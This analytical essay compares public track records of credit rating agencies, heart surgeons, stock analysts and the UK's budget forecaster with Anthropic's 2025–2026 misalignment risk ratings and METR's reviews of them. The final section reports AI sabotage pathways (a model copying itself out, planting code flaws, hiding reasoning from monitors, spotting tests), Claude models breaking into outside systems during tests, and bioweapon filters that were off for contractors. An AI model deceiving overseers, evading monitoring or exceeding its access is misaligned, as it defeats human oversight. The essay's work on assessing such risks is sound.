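Issuers have reason to prefer generous agencies. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares hiring an agency for a commercial mortgage deal to an auction in which each agency's bid is the standard it would require for a AAA rating. An agency may lower its standard to win the work. Chu also identifies a bias that arises because only the most favourable ratings get published.

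This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each have an equal chance of rating a security one notch too high or one notch too low, and the issuer hires whichever gives the higher rating. The published rating is too low only if both agencies err on the low side, which happens a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it is too high, so the average published rating is half a notch too generous.

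This also distorts the track record, because an agency's default statistics cover only the judgements that somebody paid for. If an agency judged a deal unfavourably, lost the work and turned out to be right, its statistics don't show that, because it never issued a rating.

Chu and Rysman (2019) modelled the market for commercial mortgage ratings before and during the financial crisis and found that ratings were substantially distorted in favour of issuers. The distortion shrank after the crisis. New rules may have contributed, but so may the agencies' embarrassment and investors' fresh memories of their losses.

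Besides being paid for ratings, agencies can earn money by selling clients other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* draws on further work by Baghai and Becker to argue that this income also creates a conflict of interest. A default table doesn't show which clients bought these services.

### Competition and new agencies

Even if published records helped small agencies compete, more competition doesn't reliably produce better ratings. In the best-known study of the subject, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006. According to Baghai and Becker's summary of the study, corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition increased. One explanation is that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces.

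Baghai and Becker also cite a counterexample, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), which found that ratings of insurance companies improved when a new agency challenged a monopoly. Many users of those ratings are consumers choosing life insurance, who want to know whether the insurer will still be solvent when they need it. Competition may also help more when there is one incumbent than when there are already two.

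The number of registered agencies rose from seven to ten in the first years of registration, but GAO found that the market was still highly concentrated. It noted that a new agency can take years to build a reputation, and that many private contracts and investment guidelines name the established agencies. Dodd-Frank may have made things harder for Fitch, the smallest of the big three. According to *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content*, companies became less likely to seek a Fitch rating after the Act, and Fitch's ratings had less effect on borrowing costs.

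Newer agencies have since done well in particular markets. Kroll, for example, rated more mortgage-backed securities than any other agency in 2025 (Bancroft 2026, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*). This growth doesn't show that published track records helped, because an agency can gain market share by rating more generously as well as by rating more accurately. Flynn and Ghent (2016), whom Baghai and Becker also cite, found that new agencies rating structured products gave higher ratings than the incumbents.

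The SEC's monitoring has the same limitation where it relies on market share. SEC staff publish regular reports on the agencies, most recently in April 2026, according to the SEC's list. The January 2025 report charts each agency's market share in asset-backed securities, mortgage securities and securities backed by corporate loans. These charts show which agencies issuers hired. Someone would have to compare each agency's share with its default record in the same products to learn whether accurate agencies are gaining ground.

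A small agency also needs the regulator's approval before it can benefit from its record. Egan-Jones lost the right to rate government debt and asset-backed securities more than a decade ago and recently applied to get it back. In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether the agency had the financial and managerial resources to do the work properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application in August, according to an announcement by Egan-Jones, which still hopes to resolve the SEC's concerns.

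### A good record that did not carry over

Moody's and S&P had published studies of corporate defaults for years before the financial crisis. These records were long and, on the whole, good. One agency's averages went back to 1981, according to GAO.

Corporate ratings also held up well during the crisis. In Dimitrov and colleagues' sample, which includes 2008 and 2009 but leaves out banks and other financial companies, no bond defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating. An investor who looked only at these bonds would have seen a perfect short-term record, even as mortgage securities that the same agencies had given top ratings were collapsing.

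The two kinds of rating require different skills. To rate an established manufacturer, an agency can study the company's accounts and compare it with many others that have been through several recessions. To rate a mortgage security, it has to estimate how many of several thousand loans will fail together if house prices fall, and in the 2000s many of those loans were of types that had little history. But the agencies used the same letters for both. A reader who had learned from corporate bonds that AAA meant extremely safe could not easily tell that the same rating was less certain on a new product.

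Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* lists other rating failures of the 2000s, including inflated ratings on securities backed by aircraft payments and by loans for manufactured housing. These products resembled mortgage securities far more than ordinary corporate bonds did, so separate statistics for them might have warned investors about mortgage securities.

The separate tables that the SEC now requires are useful for established products. A new product has no record, and its ten-year table will stay empty for a decade, during which investors may put large sums into it. AI assessors would face this problem more often, because the systems they assess change every few months.

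### Buyers who need a rating, whatever its quality

A published record can push an agency to be more accurate only if people who can choose which ratings to use prefer accurate ones. For decades, the law guaranteed demand for ratings. GAO cites a survey that counted 81 references to the registered agencies' ratings in US federal banking and securities rules. A money market fund, for example, could generally buy only debt in one of the two highest short-term grades, or unrated debt of similar quality. A securities firm needed less capital if at least two agencies had rated its bonds investment grade. The firm got this benefit even if it thought the agencies were careless.

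Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to remove these references, partly because the references encouraged too much reliance on ratings. This was difficult. SEC examiners told GAO that without ratings they would have no clear minimum standard to enforce, and that they lacked the skills to judge credit risk themselves. The order did not cover private contracts or state insurance regulation.

Insurance is a current example of the problem. US insurers generally need to hold less capital against highly rated investments, so an insurer may welcome a generous rating on something it has already decided to buy. Many of these ratings are private, meaning the agency shows them only to the issuer and selected investors. Private ratings accounted for 42% of the 19,443 filings on individual securities that the insurance regulators' national association reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, according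 to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, which may be a sign of healthy competition. But when both the issuer and the investor hope for a high rating, it is hard to see who would reward an agency for an accurate low one.

### What outsiders can do with rating histories

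Defenders of disclosure can accept much of this and still argue that rating histories are worth having, because a few competent outsiders can use them to check the agencies' work even if ordinary investors don't read default tables. The SEC made this argument in 2009, when it said that full histories would let anyone compare how each agency had rated a particular bond over time.

Baghai and Becker detected a shift of a tenth of a notch in S&P's ratings by comparing several agencies' ratings of the same securities. No summary table would have revealed the shift. But they took their data from a trade publication's database, and Dimitrov and colleagues used a commercial one, so neither study shows that the compulsory files made this research possible. Free rating histories are more useful to people who can't afford such databases, and a delay of a year or two matters little to a researcher.

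Outsiders had also exposed the original inconsistency at S&P by asking how it had calculated its ratings. No default record could have helped them, because the Goldman Sachs deal had not yet closed.

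## Published records of surgeons, stock analysts and budget forecasters

The credit rating rules were introduced alongside so many other reforms that nobody can say how much publication achieved by itself. Rules also require the records of heart surgeons in New York, stock analysts in the United States and the UK government's official budget forecaster to be made public. New York State calculates the surgeons' records, while the analysts' firms and the budget forecaster prepare their own.

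### New York's death rates for heart surgery

In 1989 New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The best-studied figures cover coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage. The state began publishing each hospital's death rate in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). Pennsylvania introduced similar "report cards" in November 1992.

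New York's health department collects data from hospitals and builds a statistical model. It publishes observed, expected and risk-adjusted death rates for each surgeon, according to *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons’ Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*. A death counts if it happens within 30 days of the operation or at any time during the same hospital stay.

The observed rate alone would be unfair to a surgeon who takes the most difficult cases. The state therefore estimates each patient's chance of dying from details such as age and other illnesses. The average of these estimates is the surgeon's expected rate. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the formula for the published figure:

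Risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

Suppose 2% of bypass patients die statewide. One surgeon operates on 200 very ill patients and loses six, when the model predicted eight deaths. That surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 6/8 × 2% = 1.5%. Another surgeon operates on 200 healthier patients and loses three, when the model predicted two deaths. That surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 3/2 × 2% = 3%, twice the first surgeon's, even though half as many patients died.

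The adjustment accounts only for what the hospital records. A patient's records may show diabetes, for example, while the surgeon can tell that the case is unusually severe. A surgeon can therefore improve the published figure by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

Even if risk adjustment were perfect on average, a cautious surgeon would still have a reason to refuse risky patients, because each surgeon's numbers are small. If the second surgeon in the example had lost one more patient, the risk-adjusted rate would have risen from 3% to 4%. A run of bad luck can ruin a reputation, while an equally long run of good luck does less to improve one. Dranove and colleagues add that weak surgeons have another reason to avoid difficult cases. If skill matters most in difficult operations, a weak surgeon who sticks to easy ones will look almost as good as a strong one.

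### Why the death rate fell

Early studies of New York's scheme found the effects that supporters of publication hope for. Peterson and colleagues (1998), cited by Dranove and colleagues, estimated that the report cards lowered the 30-day death rate after bypass surgery by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found that hospitals with poor ratings changed how they cared for patients, and that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

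In a survey published in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

If surgeons turned away sicker patients, the death rate after surgery could fall while more people died. Suppose 800 candidates for surgery have a 1% chance of dying after the operation and 200 have a 10% chance. If surgeons operate on everyone, 28 of the 1,000 patients die, or 2.8%. If they refuse 100 of the high-risk patients, who have a 15% chance of dying without the operation, 18 of the 900 surgical patients die, or 2%. But 15 of the refused patients also die, which brings the total to 33. Risk adjustment would correct the published rate only if the records distinguished the two risk groups.

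To get around this problem, Dranove and colleagues studied all patients who might need surgery, whether or not they had it. They used the records of about 1.8 million elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, who went into hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Many such patients are candidates for bypass surgery, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers compared changes in treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

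They measured how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994 this figure fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two report card states, while it barely changed in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients it rose by 8% to 9% both in those states and elsewhere. So surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were operating on healthier patients, even though the population at risk was not getting healthier.

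Sicker heart attack patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse under report cards. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points relative to other states. The average rate for all heart attack patients was 9.4%. Sicker patients also had more repeat heart attacks. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in another. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and benefited slightly.

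Dranove and colleagues then repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. They found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point, close to the 0.7 points Peterson found. The two sides therefore agree that the death rate after surgery fell, but they disagree about why.

There is strong evidence that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients, but it is less clear how that shift would have worsened patients' health. In the main comparison, sicker heart attack patients were about as likely to have bypass surgery as before. The clearer changes for them were fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, and longer waits for treatment. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about invasive treatment in general, but they could not observe this directly. Two states are also a small sample,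 though the harm to sicker patients still appeared when the researchers compared those states only with their neighbours.

Teaching hospitals also began to treat a larger share of the sickest heart attack patients, which suggests that the report cards helped match difficult cases to capable hospitals. The data cover at most the first four years of the schemes, so they would miss any gains from weak surgeons leaving the field or improving their skills.

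Later evidence has not settled whether public reporting does more good than harm. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of many reporting schemes, includes one study in which deaths fell no faster in Cleveland, where hospitals had their own report cards, than in the rest of the state. In an August 2026 narrative review, Leivaditis and colleagues find modest improvements in some outcomes, but also avoidance of high-risk patients and less willingness to try new techniques. They did not formally grade the studies, so their review cannot establish whether the benefits or the harms are larger.

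Dranove and colleagues propose that report cards cover everyone with a given illness, rather than only those who have surgery. If a hospital had to report on everyone who arrived with a heart attack, refusing to operate would no longer remove a patient from its figures. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in this way, and the researchers found no robust sign of avoidance there. However, these report cards used less detailed data, and the researchers had not expected them to change behaviour much.

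### Stock analysts' ratings

Analysts at investment banks and brokerage firms tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. The same banks may earn fees from that company, for example by selling its new shares, so an analyst who recommends selling can lose the bank a client. Analysts' advice was very bad at the end of the internet boom. In 2000 the shares they liked least returned almost 49% after adjustment for the market, while the ones they liked most fell by 31%, according to UC Davis' *Analysts Tied to Investment Banking More Often Urge Buys*.

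In 2002 the self-regulatory bodies for US brokers and the New York Stock Exchange introduced rules requiring each research report to show what share of the publishing firm's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell". The report also had to include a chart of the covered company's share price, marked with the firm's past ratings.

The breakdown of a firm's ratings shows readers how much weight to give a "buy", which is weak praise if the firm gives it to 70% of all shares. The chart is closer to a track record because it shows each rating alongside what the price did next. But each chart covers only one company, and the firm does not have to combine its charts into an overall score. An investor who wants to know how good the firm's ratings are has to collect hundreds of reports and calculate the result.

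In *Buys, holds, and sells* (2006), Barber, Trueman and colleagues studied 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms to measure the effect of the first disclosure. The share of "buy" ratings rose from 1996 to mid-2000 and then fell steadily. The researchers attribute the fall at least partly to the disclosure rule.

The rule can't have started the decline, because it came two years later, after the boom had ended. *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* also lists other restrictions in the same body of rules, including periods when analysts may not publish and limits on their personal trading. In 2003 ten of the largest firms also settled with regulators over conflicts of interest. Madureira (2004) found that ratings became less optimistic across the industry after the new rules, but changed most at those ten firms, which downgraded aggressively. All firms had to disclose their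 ratings, so the extra change at the ten was probably due more to the settlement than to disclosure.

The published percentages were useful to investors who knew how to read them. Shares upgraded to "buy" by firms with few "buy" ratings outperformed those upgraded by firms with many by an average of half a percentage point a month, according to a summary of the study by LeCompte, who reviews investment research. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* reports that downgrades to "hold" or "sell" predicted returns better when they came from firms that rarely issued such ratings, by a margin of 0.46 points a month.

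These results cover January 1996 to June 2003, mostly before the rules, so they show that the percentages were worth knowing, but not that analysts became better at judging companies. A firm can cut its share of "buy" ratings without any new insight by raising its standard for a "buy".

Moving the cutoff for a "buy" rating can even make the ratings look better. Suppose a firm ranks 100 shares. The top 45 go on to return 4%, the next 25 return 2% and the last 30 return nothing. At first the firm rates the top 70 "buy", and these return 3.3% on average while the rest return zero. Then it adopts a stricter standard and rates only the top 45 "buy". The average return rises to 4% for the "buy" ratings and to 0.9% for the others, although the analysts have ranked the shares exactly as before. Anyone judging whether disclosure improved accuracy would have to look at the ranking, which the required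 percentages do not show.

### The budget forecaster's yearly review

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the UK government's official forecasts of the economy and public finances. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once every financial year, publish the assessment and lay it before Parliament. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, may give the OBR guidance on timing but may not tell it which methods to use. The OBR also has a right to the government information it needs.

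The Office for Budget Responsibility evaluates its own forecasts, but the data it checks them against come mainly from the Office for National Statistics. Livermore (2026), a Treasury minister answering a parliamentary question in *Office for Budget Responsibility*, said that it must also explain why its forecasts differed from the results.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines three sets of forecasts for the financial year 2024–25. The government borrowed £152 billion that year, but the March 2024 forecast, made only a year ahead, was £87 billion. Tax and other receipts were almost exactly as forecast, while spending was £64 billion higher.

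The report divides such errors into four parts. The first is the effect of policies the government announced after the forecast, valued at what officials first expected them to cost. This part is needed because the law requires the OBR to base its forecasts on existing government policy. The second is the effect of the economy differing from the forecast, for example because wages rose faster than expected. The third is the effect of reclassification, as when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector or the Treasury moves spending from one type of budget to another. The remainder is the "fiscal forecasting difference", which includes faults in the OBR's tax and spending models, mistaken judgements and policies that cost more or less than officials first estimated.

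These are three of the report's results, in billions of pounds, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Item and date of forecast | Result | Forecast | Error | New policy | Economy | Reclassification | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance, March 2023 | 477.3 | 458.6 | +18.8 | −19.2 | +43.6 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| Onshore corporation tax, March 2024 | 90.0 | 98.4 | −8.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
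| Departments' day-to-day spending, March 2024 | 493.8 | 430.2 | +63.6 | +22.1 | 0.0 | +41.1 | +0.4 |

The largest error in the table, on departmental spending, is the least useful for judging the OBR's skill. Most of it arose because the Treasury moved the Scottish government's grant from one type of budget to another, and most of the rest because a new government decided to spend more. The much smaller error on corporation tax is more worrying, since the economy and policy explain almost none of it. The OBR traced it mainly to small companies. It has since lowered the starting point of its forecast for their tax and now models them separately from larger companies.

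The net error can also hide large mistakes. The OBR's central scenario from July 2020 underestimated spending in 2024–25 by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, largely because it did not include the surge in inflation. The two errors mostly cancelled out, so its borrowing forecast of £116 billion was only £36 billion too low. Both later forecasts were about £65 billion too low, so a simple score based on net error would rank the five-year forecast from July 2020 as the best of the three.

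One weakness of the four-way split is that errors in the "economy" column can look like bad luck, even though the OBR forecasts the economy too. In March 2023 it expected inflation of 0.9% in 2024, and the actual figure was 2.5%. A month before the OBR's forecast, the median outside forecaster had predicted 2.4%. Without the outside forecasts, a reader might have concluded that nobody could have done better. The OBR acknowledges that it underestimated how persistent inflation would be, but adds that volatile energy prices may explain part of the gap.

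The OBR also chose which five-year forecast to highlight. Its official forecast dated from March 2020, just before the first lockdown, and did not properly account for the pandemic, so the report evaluates the July scenario instead. This is sensible, and the March figures are in the supplementary tables, but a less scrupulous assessor could abuse this kind of choice.

### What the OBR changed after its errors

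The clearest example of learning came from the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Higher energy prices raise inflation directly, through fuel and heating bills, and indirectly, as workers ask for higher pay and firms pass on their costs. In March 2022 the OBR assumed that the indirect effects would add 25% to the direct one. In October 2023 it concluded that the figure was closer to 50%, and it has since changed this assumption and its equations for wages and prices. The lesson became useful again in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and the OBR had to prepare a new forecast.

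Other corrections are more mundane. After overestimating revenue from tobacco and alcohol taxes, the OBR lowered its assumptions about how much people smoke and drink. It found that it had consistently underestimated revenue from the tax on insurance premiums and plans to look for a better way to predict it. It also overestimated how far departments would underspend their investment budgets in 2023–24, made the same mistake for 2024–25, and is now reviewing its approach.

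The OBR can also use its evaluations to test outside criticism. Some economists argued that it had underestimated how much the large spending increase of October 2024 would boost growth. The OBR had forecast growth of 2% for 2025, but the economy grew by 1.4%, so it concluded that its estimate of the boost was unlikely to have been too low. This conclusion is reasonable but far from decisive, because the OBR was judging its own method on one year of data, and US trade policy may also have held growth back.

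None of this proves that the yearly review has made the OBR's forecasts more accurate. Each year brings different shocks, and there is no second OBR without a review duty for comparison. But the review does list specific faults and repairs, which a surgeon's death rate or a broker's share of "buy" ratings cannot provide.

The OBR is also less able to avoid difficult judgements. Surgeons could protect their figures by avoiding hard cases, and brokers could change the form of their ratings without becoming more accurate. The Act requires the OBR to issue forecasts at least twice a year, even during a pandemic, and the forecasts are in pounds and percentages, whose meaning the OBR can't quietly change. An AI assessor has more freedom if it can decline to test a system or redefine "low" risk. AI assessors could copy the OBR's habit of explaining its errors more easily than the conditions that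 keep its record complete.

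## Anthropic's risk ratings from 2025 to 2026 and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic rated the danger from misaligned models five times between October 2025 and August 2026. An outsider can compile these ratings into a short history of the kind that US law requires from credit rating agencies. METR reviewed several of the reports behind the ratings, often with access to unpublished evidence, so some ratings come with a second opinion.

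### Five ratings of misalignment risk

Bowman and colleagues gave the first rating on October 28, 2025, in the pilot report they wrote for Anthropic. They assessed the risk of what the company then called sabotage, in which a model acts on its own, against its developers' intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They focused on Claude Opus 4 and described the situation as of that summer.

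Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 11, 2026 rated the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, set a standard for such reports once a model reached a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic found it hard to judge whether a model had reached that level, so it promised to write the report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. This was cautious, but it also meant that less depended on the capability judgement, so people have less reason to go back and check it.

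Later that month Anthropic published the first of its company-wide risk reports. The report repeated the sabotage rating and added three others. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel types "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

In April the wording changed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company rated "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also considered it the best-aligned model it had released. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic estimated separately how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Roughly:

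Risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to make an attempt but three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half. Mythos Preview was much better at hacking and software engineering than earlier models, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

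On August 14, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In these incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic still thought its evidence could plausibly support "very low".

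| Published | Main models | Name of the danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Opus 4 | Sabotage | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 11, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| Later in February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Sabotage | Very low but not negligible |
| April 7, 2026 | Mythos Preview | Alignment risk | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
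| August 14, 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The August rating is hard to score in a track record. Events had just surprised Anthropic, which gave it good reason to trust its own argument less, so raising the rating from "very low" was probably sensible. But if a later reviewer found that all eight claims in the August report had held up, this might show that "very low" had been right.

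The August assessment also covers Model 2, which outsiders can't test. Axios reports that the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Evidence against Anthropic's claims about Model 2 would therefore have to come mainly from Anthropic or an evaluator it gives access to.

### What the ratings measured

Anthropic repeatedly changed what it was rating, so the slight increases in the table in April and August are not necessarily increases in the same risk.

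The October report covered nine pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or planting weaknesses in code. The February reports named eight, and the April report named six. The April report left out sabotage inside other AI companies and inside governments because only a small group of customers could use Mythos Preview. Still, the risk described as "higher than for previous models" was assessed over six pathways, while the earlier risk was assessed over eight.

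The definition of the danger changed too. The February reports included innocent mistakes a model makes when the stakes are high, while the April report excluded "honest mistakes". But the April report also replaced catastrophic outcomes with "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader. Readers can't tell from the published text whether these changes together made a given rating easier or harder to earn.

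The outcome is also nearly impossible to observe, unlike a missed bond payment, which is a public event with a date. In February Anthropic said it was most concerned about model actions that would make a later disaster very much more likely, such as by a proportional increase of 50% or more. A model that raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3% would have caused the outcome the rating covers, but no one could see the change.

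It is also unclear whose risk the rating describes. The February report was meant to address both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but the summary has only one rating for each danger. A company could add little to a risk that would be serious if all its competitors behaved the same way.

A later reviewer can still check the premises behind the ratings, which changed more than the ratings did. In October Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In February it argued that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. By August it considered its models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. The claims differ, so the comparison is loose, but all three concern whether a model could deceive the people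 checking it, and Anthropic's confidence seems to have fallen each time.

Other reassurances also weakened. Opus 4 made frequent errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, which limited the harm it could plan. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. Anthropic had also reasoned that a new model probably has no hidden goals if it closely resembles one that millions of people have used without signs of such goals. In April the company gave this argument less weight because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases.

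So the case for "very low" was losing support for months before the rating changed. A reader who followed only the ratings would have had no hint of this until April.

The August report makes a later check easier in one respect, because it lists four ways in which Anthropic's misalignment assessment might be wrong. Models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might more often recognise that they are being tested, and some misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Evidence on any of these could emerge within months.

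### New thresholds and a miscount

The August report also revised two capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The Next Web noted that one of them, for novel chemical and biological weapons, moved from helping an attacker to replacing scarce experts.

In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give useful help with such weapons even to a well-resourced group. A later model that gave such a group useful help but couldn't replace its specialists would be over the old threshold and under the new one. A table with "not crossed" beside both models would be accurate but would hide the most important change. Anthropic could avoid this by judging one model against both definitions, so that readers could see how the old entries relate to the new ones.

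The other revised threshold concerns automated AI research. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate this work. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that AI might speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic based its argument on how much AI had sped up its research, which is probably a better question. But this means the February and August ratings are based on different questions, and a rule against changing the scale would also have forbidden the improvement.

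Even careful readers have trouble following the ratings. The day after the August report came out, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said the ratings for two of the four dangers, misalignment and known types of weapons, had risen. It said automated research "stays at" low, but the February report had rated it "very low", so the correct number appears to be three.

Anthropic's own wording may have caused the mistake. Directly below its February table, in which three of the four ratings are versions of "very low", the company wrote that it believed "risks are low" for all of them. METR also used both terms in its review of the pilot report, agreeing in the opening summary that the risk was "low" and later that it was "very low". Using the terms interchangeably is harmless in ordinary English, since a very low risk is also low, but the most widely reported change in the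 August report was a move from one term to the other.

### The biological filters that were off

Anthropic revised its February rating for known types of weapons because of a fault in its systems. The company uses classifiers, separate programs that block a conversation if a model starts to help with a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

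In 2025 Anthropic told the public that it allowed some users to use its models without these filters and that "we manually vet these users", looking at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how they handled information security. The February 2026 report again listed manual vetting of exempted users among the safeguards. A reader would have concluded that the filters covered everyone except users Anthropic had deliberately exempted. But when the February report appeared, the contractors' traffic had been unfiltered for about nine months.

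This mistake was different from misjudging what a model can do. Anthropic had tested the classifiers by paying people to find ways around them, but such testing can't reveal that a classifier is switched off somewhere else. An inventory of every route to the models would have been more useful. METR could not have been expected to catch the problem in its review of the February report, because the review dealt with the section on automated research.

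Raising the February rating to "low" in retrospect was the right way to treat a near miss. The danger had depended on what contractors could have done, even though Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

A track record would need to include both versions of this rating, because the revised "low" alone would make Anthropic's February assessment look better than it was, and readers who saw only the original would miss the correction. Credit agencies solve this problem in their tables by keeping the starting ratings fixed.

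The correction was easy to overlook because it was in the fourth section of a 186-page report and most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web described the classifier gap as the more serious matter, and ai.rud.is called the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

Anthropic does not seem to have lost much standing with at least one of its regular critics by disclosing problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, and that he came away with a moderately more positive view, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of a voluntary disclosure have to trust the company on that point, and a legal duty to publish every revision would be meant to remove the need for that trust.

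### What METR concluded

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of an Anthropic risk report, came out on the same day as the pilot report in October 2025. It goes through the argument claim by claim and grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would probably change the conclusion. METR had seen drafts, and Anthropic revised its report in response. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant objections, and the final version contained nine minor and three significant ones. METR accepted the overall rating.

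Anthropic treated Opus 4's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons through a problem before answering, as a good place to look for bad intentions. METR's main objection was that the model could in theory do a significant amount of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. METR considered this unlikely in a model this limited, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence in the rating.

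METR also thought that Anthropic had used some weak evidence. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR replied that gullibility and competence have little to do with each other. Such objections belong in a track record even when the rating holds up, because Anthropic might use the same argument again for a model where more depends on it.

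In March 2026 METR published two reviews of the report on Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 11 version, and the other review covers a version that Anthropic sent to METR on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people inside the company used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also pointed out that its own research had found such surveys hard to calibrate. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone.

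METR agreed with the rating anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. METR's verdict is more informative than a table of hits and misses, which would count the rating as a hit without showing that Anthropic's argument did not establish it.

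The May review, like the March one, exists in two versions because Anthropic planned to revise its report after seeing the criticism. METR advised readers to use the original review, which describes the report as METR first received it. This is sound advice for anybody keeping a record, because if an assessor can revise a document and have the revised version judged, its past work will always look better than it was. Anthropic handled revisions to its April report more transparently. Three days after publication, it added a dated list of changes, one of which clarified that it had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system in tests, not the whole system.

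Outside review also lagged behind new models. When METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 and automated research appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview for at least a month.

METR published two reviews of the August report, and the October one covers misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues describe that review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology in the review but affirmed that the risk is low.

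In November METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, with much more access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

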